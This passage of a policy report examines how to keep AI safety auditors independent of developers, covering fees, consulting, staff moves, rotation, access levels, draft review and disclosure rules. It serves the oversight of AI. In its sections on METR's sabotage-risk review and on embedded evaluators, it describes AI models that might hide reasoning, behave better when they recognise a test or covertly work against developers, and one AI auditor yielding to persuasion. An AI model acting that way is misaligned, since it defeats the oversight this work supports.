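| 20% | $4 million | $0.5 million | Silence |
| 15% | $5.7 million | $0.71 million | Silence |
| 10% | $9 million | $1.13 million | Honesty |

With these invented figures, the two costs are equal at a fee share of about 13.5 percent, so a 15 percent cap would be slightly too high. Adding clients also helps little if they are developers who prefer lenient audits.

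Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher threshold than 10 or 15 percent, and note that auditors could meet a threshold more easily by working for AI companies outside the frontier or doing other kinds of work. The international accounting rules already allow for a shortage of auditors. An auditor may stay beyond five years if an outside accountant reviews each audit before the auditor issues its opinion, and if a regulator or professional body agrees that staying serves the public interest, for instance because no other firm could do the audit. An AI scheme could begin with a 30 percent limit and require the same kind of outside review for anyone above 15 percent, then lower the limit as more auditors enter the market. A strict 10 percent limit today would mostly favour large accounting firms, whose other business is much larger than any AI contract.

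Some evaluators limit how much they charge developers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone create biological threats, charges some companies only what an assessment costs and charges others nothing. It discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. Because the organisation makes no profit from these assessments, it has less reason to please a developer, although its staff may still need the contract to keep their jobs.

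### Consulting and the Enron case

An auditor that also sells consulting to a client has more income to lose by upsetting that client, and may end up judging its own advice. The standard example is Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work.

At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen estimated that its fees from Enron could grow to $100 million a year and decided that it could manage the risks of keeping the client, as Fox News (2015) reported. It evidently knew about a serious problem, because the accountants at the meeting had discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and how much he was earning from a partnership while holding that job.

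How much the consulting mattered is still disputed. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, belittled the idea that the money had made the firm less vigilant, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. CFO's description of the $100 million as consulting fees that Andersen was already receiving probably confuses the forecast with actual income. In July 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises the US Congress, still considered it an open question whether extensive consulting had compromised Andersen's independence. The audit fee alone, $25 million a year, gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy. A ban on consulting would have roughly halved the money at stake, but nobody can know whether Andersen would then have objected.

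A limit on the share of a firm's total fees that comes from one client would not have restricted Andersen's work for Enron. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so Enron's $52 million was about 0.6 percent, and even $100 million would have been little more than 1 percent. Partners in the Houston office, which handled the account, had far more to lose. The IESBA therefore also tells firms to consider how much one partner or office depends on a client. Where partners do not share profits across the whole firm, the UK rules measure the fee share against the part of the firm that determines the lead partner's pay. AI audits need a similar rule, because a global accounting firm could easily pass a 10 percent test while its AI safety unit got most of its income from two developers.

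The European Union bans auditors of public-interest companies from selling those companies many other services, including designing risk controls, doing internal audit work and taking part in management decisions. The client's audit committee can approve services that aren't banned. Once the auditor has provided these for three years in a row, the fees for them are capped at 70 percent of the average audit fee over those years. Under the same cap, the developer in the running example could buy $700,000 of consulting on top of its $1 million audit. The developer's share of the auditor's total fees would then rise from 20 to about 30 percent, so a cap on consulting needs to be paired with a cap on total fees.

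ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive*, which assesses the European reform, found that 234 audited companies had exceeded the consulting cap in 2015 and that more than half of them were below it by 2018. So the cap can change what companies buy, though this doesn't prove their audits improved. A cheaper rule restricts staff bonuses. According to the *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024) from IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, a firm may not base a lead partner's pay or evaluation on selling other services to the company that partner audits.

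For AI, the clearest candidates for a ban are writing a developer's safety framework, building its safeguards and drafting the safety arguments that the auditor will later assess. Testing is harder to classify because a developer can use an auditor's results to improve its model. SecureBio gives developers summary scores and withholds the answers to its private tests so they cannot tune a model to particular questions. Similarly, an auditor could describe a fault in detail but leave another firm to sell the repair. The developer would pay more because the second firm would have to learn what the auditor already knew.

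### People who move between developers and auditors

An auditor who used to work for a developer may have to judge former colleagues or even systems they helped build, and one who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to impress a future employer. A cooling-off period deals with both problems, but it can't do much about friendships that outlast it.

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has placed a narrow limit on auditors' moves to companies they audit. A firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or someone in a similar post worked for that firm on the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. The rule does not stop a junior auditor from taking an ordinary job with the client. In AI, ordinary jobs may be more tempting than senior posts, because a developer can pay a technical specialist far more than a non-profit evaluator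 can.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, but accept that a long one could exclude too many people. They suggest that recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task, under a lead auditor with no such ties. A former engineer might show the team where the developer stores its training logs and how an engineer could delete one, which an outsider might need weeks to learn.

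The weakness is that the lead auditor may become a front for the subcontractor who does the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say it could arise under any rules. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that improved results in financial auditing. Having to sign gives lead auditors a reason to question the subcontractor, but not the expertise to understand the answers. The contract should therefore specify which decisions the subcontractor may make. For example, the former engineer could retrieve the logs, while someone without ties to the developer decides which ones to examine and whether they show a breach.

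A designer can also keep more experts available by applying the cooling-off period only to audits of the developer a person recently left. Suppose 300 people are qualified to audit frontier AI, and 120 of them left one of six developers within the past two years, 20 from each. Barring all 120 would leave 180 people for each audit, while barring only the 20 who left the developer under audit would leave 280. Some of the extra 100 would hold shares in that developer's rivals, so the shareholding rules would still exclude them from certain roles.

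A one-year ban on moving from an auditor to a developer could discourage talented people from becoming auditors, since they would accept lower pay and also give up a valuable option. Only the lead auditor and the few people who shape the findings need such a ban. Everyone else could be required to report any job talks with the developer and leave the audit when those talks begin. The contract should also require the developer to report these talks, because an auditor who wants the job may keep quiet.

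### Does familiarity make auditors lenient?

The best large study of the question, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A single auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed the labour codes of the brands they supplied. Its auditors looked for violations such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits.

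Auditors reported 4 percent fewer violations, an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5, when their team included someone who had audited the same factory before. They reported 8 percent fewer, or 5.9, when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, so having a returning auditor had about half the effect of who paid.

Factories might improve between visits, so Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time and accounted for the number of earlier audits. The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it was less likely to have sent familiar auditors to better factories. But nobody went back to count the actual violations, whereas engineers in Gujarat did measure the actual pollution. A returning auditor may have been too trusting, or may have understood that what a newcomer would call a violation was harmless.

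General experience had the opposite effect to familiarity with a client. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, although each additional year added less. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses roughly offset the effect of familiarity. Mixed-gender teams reported 7 percent more violations than all-male teams. A good rule would therefore move auditors between clients without driving experienced people out of the profession, and would give the team's makeup as much weight as its familiarity with the client.

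### Rotating the lead auditor or the firm

In the European Union, a firm may normally audit the same public-interest company for at most ten years and must then stay away for four. Member states can extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, or to 24 if it uses two firms jointly. Lead partners must leave after seven years and wait three before returning. In the UK, lead partners on audits of listed companies must normally leave after five years and wait another five.

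These periods are too long for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model about every 110 days. At that pace, a lead auditor could assess about 17 models from the same developer in five years. Two or three years would be a more sensible limit. The European rule that senior staff should leave one at a time would help the team keep what it has learned.

Replacing the lead auditor breaks up friendships, but the firm still wants the client's money. Replacing the firm deals with both problems and brings in people who may notice what their predecessors missed. But it is expensive, because the new firm must learn how the developer trains, tests and releases its models, and the firm may miss problems while it learns.

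A fixed term reduces the value to the auditor of future work from the developer. Suppose the auditor in the running example has a three-year contract that the developer can end after any year but cannot renew. If the auditor reports an adverse finding, it still has a 40 percent chance of losing the client, and silence still costs $0.5 million on average.

| Year | Future fees at stake | Expected cost of honesty | Cheaper choice |
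|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $0.8 million | Silence |
| 2 | $1 million | $0.4 million | Honesty |
| 3 | None | None | Honesty |

Banning early termination would give the auditor less to lose by being honest in the first year too. But the developer could still influence the auditor by offering consulting work after the third year. The European four-year gap does not prevent this, since it only stops the firm from returning as auditor. An AI audit contract should also make the firm wait before selling the developer anything else.

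Evidence on whether compulsory rotation works is mixed. In ECMI's study, audit committee members thought rotation had improved audit quality and auditor independence, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent. These are the opinions of people involved in the system. The study also found that the four largest firms kept a very high share of the market, so many companies probably switched from one of them to another. Before the experiment in Gujarat, plants already had to change auditors every three years, yet their audits were unreliable. Rotation alone can't do much if the company chooses each new auditor and every candidate knows that being lenient wins business.

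Few firms are capable of auditing AI developers, so mandatory rotation between firms would soon bring the first firm back, and it might force a developer to replace a good auditor with a bad one. For now, the designer of an audit system could rotate the lead auditor every two or three years and invite a second firm to repeat some of the work, then require a change of firm once enough competitors exist.

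### Can disclosure replace a ban?

A public register of interests is less burdensome than a ban and excludes nobody from auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend a register that lists auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. They also cite evidence that disclosing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays for it.

Disclosure can backfire, however. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people who had seen a jar of coins only from a distance to guess its value, with advice from someone who had looked at it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when this incentive was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the incentive didn't adjust enough for the bias, and ended up worse off than those who didn't know. Advisers may have felt less obliged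 to be impartial once the other person had been warned, or may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted.

The effect could be smaller in real audits, because an auditor with professional standards and a signed report has more to lose than a participant in a guessing game. Disclosure can also discourage people from acquiring conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. This helps with consulting contracts and new share purchases, which auditors can refuse, but much less with a job that an auditor left last year.

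A register of auditors' interests should list past employers with dates, shares in any developer, other paid work and the percentage of the firm's fees that comes from each client. It could give the value of shares in broad ranges to protect some privacy. The register is most useful to whoever appoints the auditor, because they can choose someone else if they learn before the audit starts that the proposed lead left the developer eight months ago. Members of the public who learn this from the finished report can't tell how far to discount the findings.

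## Who controls the scope, the access and the draft report

An auditor who owns no shares in the developer, sells it no advice and has never worked there would have nothing to declare in a register of interests, but can still produce a report that favours the developer. For example, the contract might cover only the developer's best-known chatbot, and the developer might supply the tests, limit access to two weeks, choose which engineers the auditor meets and comment on three successive drafts.

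| Step | How the auditor loses control | Warning sign | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer leaves out the model or claim most likely to fail | The report gives no reasons for what it excludes | The auditor may widen the scope, and the report names each exclusion and who asked for it |
| Access | The developer grants access late or in a weaker form | Requests are still open when the audit ends | A dated log of requests, a deadline for replies, and extra time for any delay |
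| Methods | The developer supplies the tests and pass marks | Every measure in the report also appears in the developer's own documents | The auditor chooses the measures and records the pass marks before seeing results |
| Interviews | Managers choose or brief the interviewees | Several employees give the same answer in the same words | The auditor picks people from a full staff list and meets them alone |
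| Draft | The developer argues the findings down | The wording softens although no new evidence has arrived | The developer may correct only facts, and the auditor logs every change |

### Setting the scope

Developers have begun to say publicly what they want outsiders to examine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI named four areas and seven principles for assessors. Such advice is useful because a developer knows its own models best. But the developer also knows which questions it would rather avoid, and an auditor who accepts its list as given won't discover them.

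Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance, and they want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they learn more. For example, an auditor checking whether a developer tested its chatbot for hacking ability might find messages about a stronger model that only employees use. If the audit contract covers only the chatbot, the auditor can't examine the stronger model. The auditor could examine both if the contract instead covered the claim that "the developer tests every model it uses or releases for hacking ability".

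A developer can reasonably object to paying for an audit with no limits, so the contract could set aside perhaps 15 percent of the auditor's hours for questions that come up during the audit. In a $1 million audit, that would be about $150,000.

### What each kind of access reveals

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, and sometimes also the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and can retrain the model on chosen data. White-box access covers all the internals, including the activity inside the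 model as it produces an answer.

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to break into a power company's network. The refusal does not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but was trained to refuse. An evaluator could find out by testing a version without refusal training, or by retraining the model to answer such questions.

Reading answers is also a slow way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With access to the model's probabilities, an evaluator can often estimate such rates from far fewer attempts.

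To find out whether managers skipped a test before releasing a model, an auditor needs the release records and a conversation with someone who was at the release meeting, because access to the model would not reveal this. Charnock and colleagues point out that one kind of access cannot replace another. An evaluator who has read all the training data may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour), which white-box access would make easier to find.

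Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to define the "appropriate" access that the EU Code of Practice calls for, and match them to three standards mentioned in the Code. The access levels are separate from the four AI Assurance Levels.

| Access level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Answers and raw chain of thought, including from earlier versions and versions without refusal training; safety filters can be switched off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); topics in the training data; how the safety filters work; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
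| AL2 | State of the art | Also retraining on the evaluator's data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also the model's settings and tools, and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | More innovative | Also full internals and direct access to the filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

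Charnock and colleagues read the Code as setting AL1 as the minimum, though they accept that others may disagree. They think developers can already provide AL2. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, and some evaluators were getting much less than AL1. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

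With longer access, the developer may change the model during those 20 days and release a version the evaluator never tested. The contract should let the evaluator repeat the most important tests on the final version. The contract should also list documents and interviews separately, since the three levels cover tests of dangerous capabilities and do not include staff interviews.

### When the developer refuses access

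A developer that can refuse access without penalty has a strong reason to withhold a damaging log. When financial auditors can't get the evidence they need, they issue one of several standard opinions, described in International Standard on Auditing 705 and its US counterpart, AS 3105. They choose the opinion based on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect.

| Problem | Serious but confined to part of the accounts | Serious and widespread |
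|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who gives a qualified opinion accepts the accounts except for a named matter, while one who issues a disclaimer gives no opinion. Under the US standard, auditors should ordinarily issue a disclaimer if the client itself has significantly restricted their work. The SEC generally does not accept accounts with a disclaimer, so a listed company that blocks its auditor will have trouble meeting its legal duty to file accounts.

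An AI auditor could use the same opinions. If a developer withheld the results of one minor test out of 12, the auditor might conclude that the developer had followed its release rule "except that we could not verify the test of its self-harm safeguard". If the developer withheld all its testing records, the auditor would give no conclusion.

These opinions are milder than the adverse inferences that Brundage and colleagues recommend, because a disclaimer leaves a claim unproven without implying that it is false. The milder response is a better default for AI, where privacy law or export controls may prevent a developer from sharing a record. An auditor should draw an adverse inference only if the developer clearly has the record, the record would settle the question, and the developer has rejected safer ways of showing it, such as letting one auditor read it on the premises. Brundage and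 colleagues also want independent arbitration of such disputes. It would have to be quick, since a ruling after the model's release is of little use.

No rule like the SEC's attaches consequences to an auditor's disclaimer about AI safety. A contract can partly make up for this by barring the developer from telling customers that a model has "been audited" if the auditor gave no conclusion.

### Keeping each side's secrets

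Developers and auditors both have secrets to protect. If a developer trains its next model on an auditor's test questions, the next audit will show an improvement that isn't real. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests and the auditor from taking sensitive material away.

The most ambitious method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted questions. The hardware confirms which program is running, and the enclave releases only the results that both sides agreed to release. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that the tools need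 to handle large computations more efficiently and that everyone involved must be online at the same time.

For now, most auditors who need sensitive material will probably work on the developer's premises or on laptops that the developer monitors. This protects the developer better than the auditor, because whoever monitors the laptop can read the auditor's questions. Companies negotiating a merger face a similar problem and often solve it with a "clean team", whose members see the other company's confidential information but stay out of decisions it could influence. A developer's security staff could likewise monitor the auditor's laptop without passing anything to the people who train the model.

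The contract should also forbid the developer from keeping or training on the auditor's questions without consent. An auditor can check for training by hiding a unique string of characters, called a canary, in the test files. If a later model can reproduce the string, the developer probably trained it on those files.

### The developer's tests or the auditor's own

The Frontier Model Forum separates checking a developer's work ("confirmation") from testing a model by other methods ("robustness"). Outsiders can confirm the work by repeating the developer's tests, reviewing the tests' design, or following the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. Repeating a test may expose a scoring error but won't fix a bad design. A design review may show that a microbiology quiz is a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon, but it will miss a bug that appears only when the test runs.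 Reviewing the reasoning depends on documents that describe how safeguards are meant to work, and the safeguards may work differently in practice.

Outsiders who use their own methods can find failures the developer never thought to look for. This takes more time and requires rare skills, and the Forum warns that the quality of these methods varies.

The Forum suggests that checking the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or past one might also need the auditor's own tests. But the developer's tests usually determine how far the model appears to be from a threshold, so a weak test would make the model look safe and also justify the lighter check. An auditor should therefore run at least one test of its own before accepting the lighter check.

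OpenAI has outsiders review its methods in some cases because, it says, few outsiders have the equipment and expertise that large worst-case experiments require. This is plausible, but an auditor could still pick two or three of the experiments and watch the developer's engineers run them again.

The auditor's method should mostly depend on the claim. If a developer says it followed its release rule, the auditor has to examine the developer's records. If the developer says a model cannot help with a cyberattack, the auditor should try to make the model help with one.

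The Forum also describes "supplementation", in which outsiders design or run tests for the developer's internal use. This is consulting, and a firm that does it should not later audit the same tests.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard already protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the measures and pass marks before results come in, as scientists do when they register a study in advance. This makes it harder for a developer to argue, after its model fails, that the pass mark was too strict.

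### Interviewing staff

Employees may answer differently when their employer is asking. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up could have put pressure on them.

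Restrictions on quoting employees can also limit what an auditor learns from them. In November 2026, Apollo Research agreed to place a team inside OpenAI. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

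The restriction keeps gossip out of the report, but an engineer's account may be the only evidence that managers skipped a test. A better contract would let the auditor report the account anonymously and mark it as unconfirmed. It would also forbid the developer from punishing anyone for speaking to the auditor.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report argues that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, which it calls sabotage risk. It describes itself as practice for obligations the company might face later under its own safety policy. Anthropic released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

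METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. METR began on 20 August with a draft of Anthropic's report, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact, and published its review about ten weeks later. It also received a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier assessments and permission to ask Apollo Research about its findings from testing an early version of Opus 4.

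METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its conclusions to depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Anthropic answered in writing. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched the written ones. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR managed only one interview before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence.

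METR's follow-up questions achieved more. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. This mattered because a model penalised for writing down suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out and behave just as badly. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor who had only collected the signed checklist would have relied on the first answer, which may have been wrong even if Anthropic gave it in good faith.

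METR agreed that the risk was low, but objected to some of the reasoning. For instance, the model might have behaved better because it recognised a test, and METR thought Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule this out. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and it relied on the company for much of its other evidence, so a developer determined to deceive METR could probably have done so.

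Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR had only an informal understanding that this step was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. For the 2026 review, Anthropic could veto publication. METR disclosed this power and hopes to limit future pre-publication reviews to redactions. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the 2026 review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. The arrangement still fails the fifth question in the test of moderate independence, because the developer could have stopped the auditor from publishing.

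### Rules for comments on the draft

Findings can disappear from a draft for good reasons. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had improved its own report in response to many of the criticisms, which is one purpose of a review. But someone who read only the final version would not know how many problems METR had found at first.

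METR handled this better in 2026. After Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6, METR removed nine issues from its review (two significant, six minor and one already resolved in private correspondence) and listed them in an appendix. It published both versions of the review and recommended the earlier one to readers (METR, 2026). In May, it also published the original and updated versions of its review of another Anthropic report, with a list of the differences (METR, 2026).

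An auditor may also drop a finding because the developer is persuasive. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which one AI system audited another's decisions in 150 borderline cases, none of which had enough evidence to pass. When the audited system could not reply, the auditor passed none of 25 cases. When it could reply, the auditor dropped a correct objection about 12 percent of the time without new evidence, typically by turning the objection into a caveat and passing the case. Reminding the auditor to stay independent cut the rate to 4 percent.

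If the true rate without replies had also been 12 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases would have been about 4 percent, so the difference is probably real. The auditors were AI models in invented cases. Human auditors might be harder to persuade, or easier if they want another contract.

The following rules would let a developer correct mistakes without negotiating the conclusions:

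1. The auditor deposits a copy of the draft with a third party before the developer sees it.
2. The developer has one comment period of fixed length, perhaps ten business days, and comments only in writing.
3. Each comment identifies a factual error and supplies evidence. Objections to tone, emphasis or judgement go into a signed response, which the auditor attaches to the report.
4. The auditor decides what to change and logs the old wording, the new wording, the reason and who asked.
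5. The auditor drops a finding only if new evidence answers it, or if the auditor explains in writing why the original criterion was wrong.
6. If the developer fixes a problem after seeing the draft, the finding stays and the report mentions the fix.

Suppose the auditor writes in its draft, "The developer did not run the hacking test it had promised." The developer then produces records showing that it ran the test on 3 April, two weeks after releasing the model. The auditor should change the sentence to "The developer ran the promised hacking test two weeks after release." It should not accept "The developer completed testing on a revised schedule", which is true but omits that the test came after release.

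Brundage and colleagues would give developers slightly more say by letting them add context and respond to preliminary conclusions before the auditor finalises them. Under the third rule, readers can still see the developer's arguments, but not in the auditor's text.

According to Constantin, OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes little sense for a skipped test, because the developer can no longer run the test on time. The contract should allow delays only for findings that would be dangerous to publish, and should limit how long they can last.

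### Auditors who work inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI had started them voluntarily, but agreed that they did not meet Altman's commitment.

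Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how the non-profit's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies their devices and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

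The main weakness concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one but may not publish results about it. The full findings will go to the board committee and not to any outsider, so this pilot also fails the fifth question for internal models.

The other pilots show how scope can limit an otherwise free evaluator. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo has six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI. Goodfire will study the internals of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. This work may well make the models safer, but it should not count as an audit.

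Bank supervision offers some evidence of how daily contact affects auditors. US regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, and the banks do not choose the examiners or set their pay. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision at its request and found that its staff deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to challenge their superiors. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later said that the New York Fed had dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to change a critical finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. If her account is right, the pressure came from her own employer, and no contract with the bank would have prevented it.

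Examiners stationed on site can also miss problems. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank's traders lost more than $6 billion in 2012. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its regular reports and that the examiners had failed to follow up. These cases show that capture remains a danger even when the audited company pays no fee, but they cannot show that daily contact caused the failures, because none of them compares stationed examiners with visiting ones.

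### Reviewers on the manufacturer's payroll

Aviation went further than banking and let manufacturers' employees do part of the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised Boeing staff to check on its behalf whether aircraft met safety rules. Boeing paid these staff and managed their careers. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

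A congressional investigation cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not fully understand the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The employees' position was therefore only part of the problem, and independent reviewers with the same incomplete information might also have missed the danger.

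In 2020 Congress kept the system of delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee who does this work, and made it unlawful for managers to interfere with them. Both protections would suit auditors stationed at an AI developer, who should also have an employer and a manager outside the company. The staff who collect evidence on site could rotate every six to twelve months and send what they find to a colleague elsewhere, who would judge it and sign the report. That colleague will sometimes misunderstand how the developer works, and so should be able to question its engineers directly, but would not have to work in the same office as them.

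## What the auditor may share, and with whom

Confidentiality clauses often forbid an auditor to disclose any non-public information about the client without its consent. Suppose an auditor learns two non-public facts: how a developer trains its models, and that it ran a promised hacking test two weeks after releasing a model. The clause rightly stops the auditor from giving the training method to a rival, but it also stops the auditor from telling anyone about the late test. The developer may not have intended this, since lawyers use much the same wording for any supplier who might see sensitive information.

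A better clause would list the kinds of information and specify who may receive each. The developer would still control its trade secrets, but not the auditor's findings.

### Who should see what

In the tables below, "required" means the auditor must share the information, "allowed" means it may, and "barred" means it must not. These are recommendations, and current law imposes few of them. The first table covers information that could do harm if it spread.

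| Reader | Trade secrets | Security flaws | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Allowed: they belong to the company | Required if serious: the board answers for the risk | Barred: directors need the conclusion, not the instructions |
| Management | Allowed: managers already control them | Required at once: someone has to fix the flaw | Allowed for the few who build safeguards |
| Other staff | Allowed only for those who already have access | Allowed for those fixing the flaw | Barred unless their work needs it |
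| Regulator | Required on request if a finding depends on them | Required if serious and unfixed | Required for an agency that can store it safely |
| Oversight body | Allowed on the premises, to check the audit | Allowed on the premises, to check the audit | Barred unless its inspectors have clearance |
| Other auditors | Allowed for a back-check on the same secrecy terms | Allowed for a back-check | Allowed only for specialists repeating that test |
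| Rival developers | Barred: they would gain an unfair advantage | Allowed as a general warning if they may share the flaw | Barred: more copies mean more leaks |
| Public | Barred: rivals read what the public reads | Allowed after a repair or a fixed deadline | Barred: criminals could use it |

The second table covers information that the developer may want to see or to suppress.

| Reader | Test questions | Adverse findings | Terms of the contract |
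|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Barred: directors don't need them | Required in full | Required: managers may have agreed to weak terms |
| Management | Barred: the developer could train on them | Required, so that it can correct facts | Allowed: it signed them |
| Other staff | Barred, for the same reason | Required in the public version: staff may notice errors | Required where they cover talking to the auditor |
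| Regulator | Allowed on request | Required in full | Required |
| Oversight body | Required on request: it has to judge the test | Required in full | Required |
| Other auditors | Allowed for a back-check | Required for the next auditor | Required for the next auditor |
| Rival developers | Barred: they could train on them too | Allowed in the public version only | Allowed in the public version only |
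| Public | Barred until the auditor retires the questions | Required, with redactions | Required for scope, payment, access and redaction |

Security flaws are the hardest findings to set sharing rules for. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a prompt that defeats one company's safety filter may defeat a rival's. Saying nothing would leave the rival's customers exposed, but if the auditor shares the prompt, a careless rival could leak it before the first developer has repaired its filter. A general warning, such as "check how your filter handles requests presented as repair work", gives the rival enough to start looking without identifying the first developer.

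The next auditor needs the findings because a developer might otherwise dismiss one firm and hire another that doesn't know what the first one found. In the US, a listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor must write a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's version. An AI audit contract could copy this rule almost word for word. The Illinois developer that dismissed its auditor over a missing risk assessment would then have to explain publicly why the auditor left, and the auditor could contradict it.

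### Who may redact, and what

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted or summarised version to everyone else. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, so the auditor should either write it or sign a statement that it is fair. Illinois leaves the summary to the developer. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. A public summary should therefore identify the model version and list the changes that would make the summary out of date.

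SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but it does not let them remove unfavourable results. It uses an existing list of dangerous biology topics, or consults academics, civil society and governments, to decide what is too hazardous to publish. It also tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's to prevent its results from being quoted out of context.

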